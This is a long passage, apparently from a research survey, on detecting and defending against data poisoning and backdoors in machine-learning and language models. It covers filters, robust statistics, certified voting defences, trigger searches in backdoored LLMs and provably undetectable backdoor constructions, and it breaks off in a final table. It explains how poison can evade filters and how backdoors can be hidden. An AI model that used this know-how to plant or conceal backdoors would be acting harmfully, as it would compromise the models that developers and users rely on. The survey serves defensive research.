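TraceGuard found at least 90% of the bad examples in every data set. In 13 of the 19 cases, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time on a model trained on the filtered data, although one of those 13 attacks had hardly worked even without filtering.

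High recall wasn't always enough to stop an attack. On one data set TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, and the attack still worked about 94% of the time. This makes sense if an attack needs a certain number of poisoned examples, because its success then depends on how many remain. If 250 are enough, a filter with 95% recall stops an attack that uses 1,000 examples, since only 50 remain, but not one that uses 5,000, since 250 remain. Some poisoned data sets have kept their effect even after filtering and rewriting.

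The method did worse in the stress tests. When the researchers varied the amount of poison for one attack, the program caught none of it at any of the four rates they tried below 5%, but still removed 10% of the data. In the main comparison, it had caught all of that attack's poison, even though the poison made up only about 0.3% of the data, judging by the removal figures. The method therefore seems quite sensitive to what else is in the collection. It also depends on the CLIP model. Switching versions changed recall on the same data from 100% to 1%.

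Li and colleagues also tried attacks adapted to their filter. For two attacks, the changes that hid the poison best also ruined the attack, as their theory would suggest. For a third, the filter's recall fell from 100% to about 13%, and the attack stayed about as strong.

### A billion documents with 250 bad ones

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how rare the bad examples are. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that if 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a model of any size, sampling and manual inspection become harder as training sets grow. If people read a random million out of a billion documents, they have a 78% chance of seeing none of the 250.

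Now suppose the developer has a filter with 99% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, far better than the average result of any filter above. It flags about 248 of the 250 poisoned documents, along with about a million good ones. Only one flagged document in about 4,000 is bad. In general,

share of flagged examples that are bad = ε × recall / (ε × recall + (1−ε) × false-alarm rate)

| Contamination rate ε | Share of flagged examples that are bad |
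|---|---|
| 10% | 99% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 9% |
| 0.000025% (250 in a billion) | 0.025% |

The same filter that is nearly always right about ordinary label errors is nearly always wrong about rare poison.

How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the flags. The filter would be excellent for removing poison, since deleting all million flagged documents would remove only 0.1% of the text and leave two or three poisoned documents. But it would be close to useless for finding out whether anyone has attacked the training set, because checking the flags at one minute per document would take more than 16,000 hours. With TraceGuard's average rates, the developer would have to delete 54 million documents to remove 246 bad ones, and could not assume that those 54 million were a random selection.

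Combining filters helps less when they make the same mistakes, as real filters tend to. If a second filter had the same rates and made its mistakes independently, requiring both to agree would cut the false alarms from a million to a thousand and still catch 245 of the 250. In practice, an unusual but valid document looks odd in several ways at once, so both filters are likely to flag it. On one collection with no poison, TraceGuard removed 5% of all examples but 43% of those that ranked in the top tenth on three or more of its six measures.

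### Valid examples that look like mistakes

The pictures that confident learning wrongly flagged in the audit included part of an antique sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside a cockpit, correctly labelled as an airplane. A model has seen few pictures like these, so it confidently predicts a different label. Removing them makes the training set look cleaner but leaves the model worse at recognising unusual airplanes.

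In the Waterbirds data, this could harm a whole group. A standard network misclassifies 40% of new pictures of waterbirds on land. At that rate, it would misclassify about 22 of the 56 such pictures in the training set, even though their labels are correct. A developer who deleted those pictures would shrink the rarest group by about 40% and make the shortcut from background to bird even more reliable in the remaining data.

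Northcutt and colleagues try to compensate for deleted examples by giving the remaining ones in each class more weight. In the e-mail example, the method estimates that 960 messages are really spam and that 900 of those are labeled correctly, so each remaining spam message would get a weight of 960/900, or about 1.07. This restores the balance between spam and legitimate mail, but it can't restore the balance within a class if the deleted messages were mostly of one type.

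TraceGuard's errors were also uneven across sources. On a poison-free mixture of equal parts from four sources, it removed 20% of the examples overall, but 41% of those from one source and 6% of those from another. A developer can check for this by comparing removal rates between sources, languages or groups of people, if the dataset identifies them. Correcting flagged labels by hand avoids the problem, but only works when there are few enough for people to check.

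### Backdoor or feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no filter can recognise backdoors in general, however good its statistics. One of them, Mądry, had helped devise spectral signatures. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the network more likely to classify it as a cat. Every label was correct, and a picture of a cat in a hat is unusual but possible.

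Ordinary training data can contain features that work just like triggers, although no attacker planted them. Pasting a tennis ball into a picture can make a network trained on unmodified ImageNet predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes a network trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to predict "deer".

Two data sets can be identical even if an attacker added the hats in one and cat owners really did dress up their pets in the other. A filter that uses only the data has to give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. Kearns and Li's proof about malicious noise uses the same idea. Any defence therefore needs an assumption about the clean data or the attack, and it fails when an attacker violates that assumption. Spectral signatures assume that poisoned examples are separate from clean ones in the network's internal representations, while other methods assume that a trigger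 is small or that poisoned examples don't help the model on clean ones.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as

strength at k = output with k+1 examples − output with k examples

where "output" is how well a model does, on average, on examples with the feature after training on that many others with it. To measure this for a red square planted in 1% of CIFAR-10's training pictures, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. (Their practical detector uses a cheaper approximation, which they report works against a range of standard attacks.) They defend the assumption by pointing out that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a filter would have no reason to flag the weaker one first.

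This assumption can fail when a data set contains rare valid examples. The researchers illustrate a strong natural feature with a rare breed of dog, since a few more pictures of it quickly improve a model's accuracy on that breed. In a data set with no backdoor, the strongest feature might be something like this, and removing every example of it would be a mistake.

One reply to the whole argument is that developers often know more than the data alone shows. They would have reason to suspect 300 pictures of cats in hats if all of them came from one new account in the same week, or from a domain that had recently changed owners, and no analysis of the pictures could reveal this. Records of where each example came from can distinguish the two otherwise identical data sets, though much web data has no reliable record of this kind.

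Whether anyone planted the feature may also matter less than it seems. If a classifier calls a dog a cat because the dog is wearing a hat, its developer will want to fix that either way. But the right fix can depend on where the hats came from. Deleting the examples makes sense if someone planted the hats, but if they occur naturally in the data, it would be better to add pictures of dogs in hats.

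## Can a training method tolerate bad data it has not found?

Some bad examples will get past any filter, so it helps to use a training method that they have little effect on. For a single list of numbers, the median does this, since replacing 1% of the values can't move it by much more than 0.01 standard deviations. But most models have many parameters, and small errors in each of them can add up to a large one.

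### Averages in many dimensions

Suppose each example consists of d = 10,000 numbers, and in clean data each number independently follows the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An attacker replaces 1% of the examples with lists of all 1s. A value of 1 is ordinary for any single number. Each bad example is also √10,000 = 100 from the centre, about as far as a clean example.

The bad examples move the mean of each number by 0.01 and the median by about 0.0127. Over 10,000 numbers, the estimate is therefore 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 away from the true centre if the developer takes means, and 1.27 away if the developer takes medians, so taking the median of each number separately gives no protection here. In both cases the error grows like ε√d. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) note in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that the geometric median, the point with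 the smallest total distance to all the examples, can fail in the same way. A stricter median, which John Tukey proposed in 1975, has an error of only about ε for such data in any number of dimensions, but no known method computes it quickly when d is large.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, found a fast method whose error doesn't grow with d. It uses the fact that the bad examples, though ordinary in each number, are extreme in one combination of them. Along the diagonal direction, clean examples have a standard deviation of 1, while every bad example lies at 100. The variance in that direction is therefore 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 100, compared with about 1 in directions at right angles to it. The method, called a filter, works as follows:

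1. Compute the mean of the data and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would have, return the mean and stop.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each example lies from the centre along that direction and remove those that lie too far out.
4. Go back to step 1.

Step 3 compares the number of examples beyond a given distance with the number expected in clean data. On the bell curve, about one value in 16,000 lies more than four standard deviations from the centre. If 1% of the examples lie that far out, nearly all of those must be bad, so removing them discards very little good data.

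The filter can stop before it has found every bad example. If a share ε of bad examples still moves the mean by a distance s, those examples must lie about s/ε from the centre on average, and they add about ε(s/ε)² = s²/ε to the variance. An excess variance of λ therefore limits the shift to about

s ≈ √(ελ)

With 1% bad data and an excess variance of 0.05, the bad data can shift the mean by about 0.02. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) describes this link between mean and variance as the starting point of many robust methods. The spectral signatures in the previous section apply much the same idea to a network's internal representations.

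### What the clean data must be like

The filter needs the clean data to be stable, which informally means that removing any small share of the clean examples barely changes their mean or covariance (*Outlier-Robust Sparse Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, 2022). Without this stability, an attacker could do serious damage just by deleting a few examples.

The condition on the clean data also determines the smallest error that any method can guarantee. Diakonikolas and Kane give these limits, shown here without constant factors and for a standard deviation of 1.

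| Clean data | Smallest guaranteed error | With 1% bad data |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve in every direction | ε | 0.01 |
| Tails no heavier than the bell curve's | ε√ln(1/ε) | 0.02 |
| Limited variance, nothing else known | √ε | 0.1 |

The limit in the last row is much higher because 1% of the clean examples could lie 10 standard deviations from the mean. They would add only about 1 to the variance but move the mean by 0.1, and no method could tell whether they were genuine. Collecting more data doesn't lower any of these limits. In *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020) showed that filtering can reach the last limit, because even data with only limited variance contain a large stable subset.

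The method also needs a lot of data. If a fraction ε of the data is bad, reaching an error of about ε in d dimensions takes on the order of d/ε² examples, or 100 million for 10,000 dimensions and 1% bad data. According to *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), a direct implementation of an early version was so conservative that it often removed no outliers. The revised version worked in hundreds of dimensions, far fewer than the billions of parameters in a language model.

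In principle, the filter can also protect training, because each step averages the pulls of many examples on the parameters. In 2019 several of the same researchers published Sever, which trains a model, filters the examples by their pulls and trains again. But a robust average gives little protection against a backdoor. Poisoning 250 of 155 million documents hardly changes the average or variance of the pulls, so it would not trigger the filter.

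### Leaving out the examples with the highest loss

A simpler approach is to ignore the examples that the model fits worst. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018) describes a method that first trains the model on all the examples. In each later round, it ranks all of them by their current loss and updates the model only on a fixed share with the lowest loss. An example dropped in one round can therefore return in the next.

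Dropping the examples with the highest loss works well against random label errors because networks learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so mislabelled examples have a high loss early in training. But the developer has to guess how many examples to drop. If 20% of the labels are wrong and the program drops 10% of the examples, at least half of the wrong labels remain.

*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) explains when a low loss indicates a correct label. Roughly, the correct label has to be the most common one within each true class. Newsletters that users usually report as spam violate this condition. If users report 60% of them, a model that learns this pattern gives each newsletter a spam probability of 0.6. The loss is then −ln 0.6 = 0.51 for the wrong label and −ln 0.4 = 0.92 for the correct one, so trimming removes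 the correct labels first.

The paper also warns that losses may not be comparable between classes. Early in training, for instance, a model may give a rare class a low probability even when the label is correct. The paper therefore recommends ranking examples within each class by their average loss over training.

That doesn't help a rare group within a class, such as the waterbirds on land, which trimming could remove just as a filter could. Group DRO does the opposite of trimming and gives more weight to groups with a high loss. A developer can't choose between the two from a high loss alone, because it can come from a wrong label or from a rare but valid example.

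Later methods are meant to be less abrupt. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) gives rarely selected examples another chance, since some of them are correctly labelled but hard to learn. *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) points out that some selected low-loss examples still have wrong labels, and argues against weighting all the selected examples equally. Neither change would do much against a backdoor with an obvious trigger, because the poisoned examples have a low loss once the network has learned the trigger.

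### Certificates by voting

Trimming does not guarantee anything about a particular prediction. A certificate is a proof that a given prediction will stay the same if up to a stated number of training examples are altered. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain one by splitting the training data into parts (50, for example), training a separate model on each part and taking a vote among the models.

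An inserted example goes into only one part, so it can change only one model. This holds only if the program assigns each example to a part by a calculation on the example itself, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. If it assigned examples to the parts in rotation, one insertion would move every later example to a different part and could change all 50 models. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model.

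Suppose 35 models vote for "cat" and 15 for "dog". In the worst case, each inserted example turns one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote and shrinks the lead by two. After nine insertions the vote is 26 to 24, and after ten it is 25 to 25. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins. If that is "cat", the prediction survives ten insertions, and otherwise nine. In general, the number is

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

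rounded down, after subtracting one vote from the lead if the runner-up would win a tie. Deleting an example counts the same as inserting one. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the old version disappears from one part and the new version may appear in another. The vote of 35 to 15 therefore withstands only four or five altered examples.

The proof assumes nothing about the clean data or the kind of poison. It also works when the developer's data are already poisoned. If an attacker has inserted no more examples than the certificate allows, training on the clean data would have led to the same prediction. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data.

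A certified prediction can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the models classify correctly with a certificate of at least a given size. The last column in the table of Levine and Feizi's results gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Data set and number of parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
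|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs, 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

Handwritten digits are so easy to classify that a vote among 3,000 models, each trained on only 20 images, is right 93% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers nine changes among 50,000 images, and accuracy falls to 70%, compared with well over 90% for a good network trained on all the images. Splitting the data into more parts raises the largest possible guarantee, which is half the number of models, but makes each model worse. With 1,000 parts, the CIFAR-10 vote is right less than half the time, so certified accuracy is below 50% for any number of changes.

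Training takes little extra computation because each model sees so little data. The 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 1.5 minutes each on one processor. But every prediction requires running all 50 models. Splitting is also likely to hurt rare groups most, because each part would get only about one of the 56 waterbirds on land, which is hardly enough to learn from.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets somewhat larger certificates by using each example in several models according to a fixed plan, but this requires training more models. In some settings, there is too little data to split effectively. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies networks that classify linked items, such as papers that cite one another. Labels and links are so scarce that it could split the data into only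 about ten parts when an attacker might change either. The resulting certificates were almost useless, even against a single poisoned label or link.

### When only the labels are in doubt

Certificates can be much larger if the attacker can change labels but not images. To test this case, Levine and Feizi first trained a network to learn useful features from all the CIFAR-10 images without labels. They then trained 1,000 simple classifiers on those features, with 50 labels each. The vote was right 89.0% of the time, compared with 44.5% when each of 1,000 models learned only from its own part of the data. At least half of the test images were correctly classified and certified against 392 wrong labels.

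Without such a defence, a few wrong labels can be enough to change a classifier's answer. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of flipped labels that would let some linear classifier fit the data and give a chosen wrong answer. Flipping two labels among thousands was enough for such a classifier to classify one handwritten 0 as a 4. The developer's training method might choose a different classifier, so this number measures how vulnerable the data are and does not predict what an attack would achieve. Finding the exact number is computationally hard, so their program calculates lower and upper bounds.

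The voting proof assumes that one wrong label can change a model's vote, which is very pessimistic for a model trained on 5,000 labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many label flips each model can withstand, and then the fewest flips needed to overturn the vote.

A very wide neural network behaves almost like a formula in which each training label adds a fixed amount to the score, which makes it possible to calculate how many flipped labels a prediction can withstand. With two classes labeled +1 and −1, an attacker does best by flipping the labels that contribute most. Suppose the score is 10 and the largest contributions are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.8. Each flip lowers the score by twice the label's contribution, so the score falls to 6, 3, 1 and then −0.6. The fourth flip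 changes the answer, so the prediction is certified to withstand exactly three.

On CIFAR-10, ten models trained this way withstood a median of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 models of the same kind. In some other tests, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than any group of voting models. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore question whether the data needs to be split into many parts.

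Their evidence supports that doubt only for a narrow class of models. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, though the error shrinks as real networks get wider. The network tested on CIFAR-10 also had no non-linear step and used features from another network, so it was in effect a linear classifier. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' median of 219 is still well below Levine and Feizi's 392, even though it covers only correctly classified images, which makes it a more lenient measure.

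### Certificates for text

A language model chooses one token after another, and each choice affects all the later ones. A certificate for the fifth token is therefore useless if the attacker can change the first. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) addresses this by having the models vote on each token before any of them moves on to the next. The certificate for a whole passage is then the smallest certificate among its tokens.

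A stability guarantee means that no token in the passage changes. A validity guarantee means that the models do not produce a particular harmful output, though they may produce something else. Suppose that, among 20 models, ten vote to start an answer with "You", nine with "To" and one with some other harmless word. Moving one vote from "You" to "To" changes the winner, so the answer isn't stable. But if the harmful answer starts with "Sure", which has no votes, the attacker has to take votes from both leading words. After six changes, "Sure" would have six votes and either "You" or "To" would still have at least seven, so the attacker has to change seven votes to make "Sure" win.

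In their largest experiment, they split 50,000 examples of requests and the matching software tools into 500 parts of 100. They fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, on each part. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the models' vote pick a different tool. The largest possible figure for 500 models is about 250, so the models were nearly unanimous.

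The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. Ghitu and Wicker don't compare this with a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so it's unclear how much splitting the data reduced accuracy. On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the 500 models in parallel would remove the delay but need far more hardware. Training only the last three layers of each copy made answers about six times as fast, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

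Certificates for ordinary conversation were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker split a dataset of human preferences between answers into 20 parts and trained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on it.

| Basic vote of 20 models | OLMo-1B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen1.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token certified as stable, one change | 94.6% | 86.3% | 91.8% |
| First token certified as stable, nine changes | 45.5% | 9.6% | 22.5% |
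| Average length certified as stable, one change | 6.1 tokens | 5.8 tokens | 6.3 tokens |
| Average length certified as stable, nine changes | 0.5 tokens | 0.3 tokens | 0.5 tokens |

A more elaborate vote with a run-off raised these figures, but the certified text was still only about eight tokens long with one change. Validity held for longer, as the attacker could not force the start of a chosen unsafe answer for 20 to 25 tokens on average with one change, and for 8 or 9 with nine changes.

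These guarantees cover only the data used for fine-tuning. All the copies start from the same pretrained model, so if its pretraining data contained a backdoor, every copy could inherit it, and they would then agree because of the backdoor. Levine and Feizi's certificates for labels have a similar gap, because all their classifiers share one set of features.

Voting may protect against much more poison than the certificates guarantee. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with a known attack, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against single models but at most 5.7% against the vote. With that much poison, every part of the data contains some, so the certificate guarantees nothing. Voting may still have helped because each model was trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, which may be too few to learn the attacker's behaviour.

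### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a general limit on what any defence can achieve. Suppose the best possible learner needs at least n clean examples to get a certain input right. Then, with N training examples, no defence can tolerate more than about

N/n

poisoned ones, apart from a constant factor. If a task takes 1,000 examples to learn, 50,000 examples can withstand something like 50 poisoned ones, and 500,000 can withstand about 500.

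The reasoning resembles Kearns and Li's proof with two indistinguishable worlds. The harder it is to tell two worlds apart with clean data, the fewer examples an attacker has to change to make them look alike. If the data in the two worlds differ in only 1% of examples, the attacker has to change only 1% of the training data, and a learner needs on the order of 100 clean examples before it is likely to see any difference.

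Wang and colleagues prove the limit for three simple kinds of task. In the first, the learner has to memorise m unrelated facts. It needs about m examples to have a good chance of seeing a given fact, and an attacker who controls about 1/m of the data can match the genuine examples of that fact. In the second, the learner matches well-separated clusters to their labels, and in the third, it classifies points drawn from several bell curves. For other tasks, the limit remains a conjecture.

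If the conjecture is right, voting is close to the best possible defence. If a model needs n examples to be right more often than not, a developer can divide N examples into N/n parts and train one model on each. The number of poisoned examples that the vote is guaranteed to withstand is then proportional to N/n, and the most promising way to raise it would be to find models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by adding altered copies of the training images, which let models reach the same accuracy with about half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third on traffic signs. The guaranteed number roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on traffic signs.

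The limit applies to one input at a time, and some inputs are easier to protect than others. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the limit may therefore overestimate how much an attacker can reduce overall accuracy. An attacker may need different poisoned examples for different inputs, so being able to change any single prediction doesn't necessarily mean being able to change many at once.

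### Does it conflict with the 250 documents?

Under the conjecture, the amount of bad data a training method tolerates can grow in proportion to the amount of clean data. But Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, whether the model was trained on 12 billion or 260 billion tokens.

The two results are compatible, because N/n is an upper limit for the best defence and ordinary pretraining isn't designed to reach it. Pretraining combines all the data in one model's weights, and additional clean text contains no evidence about the trigger. The extra text would help if the developer used it to train more models and combined their predictions by vote.

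By a rough calculation, the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model would be enough to train 21 separate models of the smallest size, with 600 million parameters each. An attacker who could aim documents at particular parts of the data would have to corrupt 11 of the 21 models. At 100 to 250 documents per model, that would take 1,100 to 2,750 documents. With ten times as much text and ten times as many models, the number would be about ten times as high, as the conjecture allows. But the developer would have a group of much weaker models instead of one with 13 billion parameters. This is an extrapolation, since Souly and colleagues didn't test voting models, but a small version of the experiment would take fairly little compute.

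The formal certificate would be far smaller than this estimate. It assumes that a single document can change a model's vote, so 21 unanimous models would be certified against only 10 documents. A certificate against 250 documents would require at least 500 models. Each would train on about 520 million tokens, enough for only 26 million parameters by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

The number of poisoned documents a defence could tolerate also depends on the value of n for inputs that contain the trigger. If the learner can assume that an unfamiliar string doesn't change how a text should continue, it can learn the right continuation from ordinary text, and n is finite. Without that assumption, gibberish might be the correct continuation after the trigger, and no amount of text without the trigger could rule that out. In that case n is infinite, and no defence can be sure to tolerate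 even one poisoned document.

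## Can a model already trained on bad data be recognised and repaired?

Many people who use a model never see its training data. A company that downloads a language model, for example, gets only the weights. Ordinary tests of the model seldom include a backdoor's trigger. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a tester needs about three million random prompts for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) adds that a trigger can be an ordinary phrase such as "the year is 2024", so filtering out odd strings would miss such a trigger.

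Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature before they test its behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). The signature shows whether anyone has changed the file since its release. It does not show whether the training data was poisoned, since the developer may have signed the model without knowing it was.

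Comparing a model's weights with those of an earlier version is also of limited use against bad training data. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a backdoor planted by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons. Detecting it reliably required the original weights. Such an edit stands out in a comparison because it changes a few weights a lot, whereas training changes many weights at once. If the pretraining data was poisoned, there is no clean original to compare with.

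### Searching for the trigger

An auditor who has the weights can search for an input that sets off the backdoor. Bolun Wang and colleagues proposed an early method, Neural Cleanse, for image classifiers in 2019. For each class, a program looks for the smallest patch that makes the network put any picture into that class. Suppose a road-sign classifier needs a patch of about 100 pixels for most classes but only 10 for "speed limit". The unusually small patch suggests a planted shortcut, and it probably resembles the trigger.

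The search works because a classifier has a limited number of classes and a program can adjust pixels gradually. A language model can give an unlimited number of answers, and a program can't gradually change one token into another.

*ToxScreen* tests what an auditor can do with a language model's weights and a suspicion about what the model might do wrong, such as answering harmful requests. The auditor has no training data and no clean copy of the model. The benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models, most of them fine-tuned on data that was 10% poisoned.

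One method of searching for a planted trigger adds five tokens to a harmful request and keeps swapping them for others that make an answer starting with "Sure, here is" more likely. This method and its variants found jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's refusals whether or not anyone has poisoned it, but they never found a planted trigger.

A simple search did better. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 candidate tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

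A real audit would be harder, because the researchers had put the trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had been in training. The look-up already takes 3.6 million answers per model. For a two-token trigger, the same vocabulary would give 576 million pairs and require about 86 billion answers.

The study gives no overall false-alarm rate, but some of its examples are discouraging. One Qwen model had a backdoor that made it label harmful requests as safe. The trigger ranked first among the candidates, but this meant little because 97% of random candidates had the same effect. In two other models, the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th.

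The researchers reduced the false alarms with a second measure, which captures how strongly changes to the input affect the link between the weights and the model's refusal. This link is strong when a model refuses a request, and a planted trigger weakens it by bypassing the refusal. Keeping only candidates that lowered the measure by at least 20% removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. However, the paper's methods section specifies a stricter cut-off of 30%, so it would be good to test the 20% cut-off on new models.

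Auditors may not need the exact trigger to expose a backdoor. A model trained to react to phrases about Joe Biden also misbehaved up to 97% of the time when a prompt mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger set off backdoors. However, finding a similar phrase that sets off a backdoor may not be enough to identify it.

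### Getting the model to repeat its poison

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that works without prior knowledge of what the backdoor does. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise some training examples. As The Hacker News (2026) describes it, the scanner first extracts memorised text from the model and picks out suspicious fragments. It then scores each fragment, partly by whether the fragment changes the model's outputs and internal attention in ways typical of a trigger. The scanner needs access to the model's weights but no further training.

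*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a good result, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on all 13.

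A model doesn't always reproduce the poisoned data it has memorised. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter generated 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and even that text would not have triggered it.

A scanner designed to find triggers can miss models that were poisoned without one. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran a publicly released trigger scanner on 18 models that researchers had poisoned to give biased answers on a particular task, without using a trigger. The scanner flagged none of them, and their median suspicion score was slightly lower than that of clean models (0.14 compared with 0.17). Fragments of the biased content did appear in the text the scanner extracted from all 18, so a program that checked that text for bias might have caught some of them.

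### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a loan classifier. The company controls the training itself, so it doesn't need to plant bad examples.

Their first construction uses a digital signature, a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The network checks whether small details of each loan application form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, it reverses its decision, and otherwise it behaves normally. Finding an input on which this network differs from the same network without this check would require forging a signature. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. But an auditor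 who reads the weights may notice the signature check.

The second construction is undetectable even to an auditor with the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network that turns an input x into many features of the form

cos(2π(g·x + b))

where the vector g and the number b are random and stay fixed during training. Training only decides how much each feature counts. The dishonest company draws the vectors g so that they look like ordinary bell-curve noise, but for a secret vector s, g·s is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input shifts every cosine by half a period, which reverses its sign:

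cos(2π(g·(x+s) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b))

All the features change sign, and so does the decision. Telling these vectors from truly random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve those problems.

Neither theorem shows that poisoned data can plant an undetectable backdoor. The second also doesn't cover networks in which training adjusts all the weights, such as language models. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted through data would be detectable, because methods such as spectral signatures exist.

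Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues more generally that poisoning cannot plant a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard for a defender to learn. This holds if the attacker's secret rule for which inputs are triggers reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training plants the backdoor successfully, the model has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training.

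Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in training, the backdoored models told new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender's models with 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on the remainder when a secret weighted sum of its numbers was divided by 1,024. Both the backdoored models and the defender's models did no better than chance on new lists under this rule, although the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples.

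The proof assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggers, which most auditors lack, and it excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has tailored to a secret key. In another experiment, a search tool called Piccolo supplied such examples, using knowledge of the malicious reply. This worked well when a trigger consisted of one or two strings but mostly failed when it required ten strings together.

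### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that runs the suspect model on random inputs and calculates the desired answer from the outputs.

Suppose flats are worth 2,000 euros per square metre, and a model prices them correctly except for a backdoor that makes it value a flat of exactly 100.37 square metres at 1 euro. A buyer could instead ask about two random sizes, say 60 and 80 square metres, and get 120,000 and 160,000 euros. A straight line through these points gives the correct price of 200,740 euros for 100.37 square metres. Repeating this with other random sizes and taking the median protects against the occasional query that hits a backdoor.

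The method doesn't need the model's weights or any information about the bad data. But the correct answers must follow a straight-line rule at least approximately, the distribution of inputs must be known, and the model must be accurate on most inputs. The paper also covers polynomials and functions such as shallow decision trees.

Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the model's prices at 60 and 80 square metres are each off by 1,000 euros in opposite directions, the calculated price is off by about 3,000 euros. With n features instead of one, the basic method can magnify errors by a factor of order n. The harder obstacle for language models is that nobody knows a simple formula for the correct continuation of a text.

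### What each repair needs to know

| Repair | Knowledge of the bad data | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
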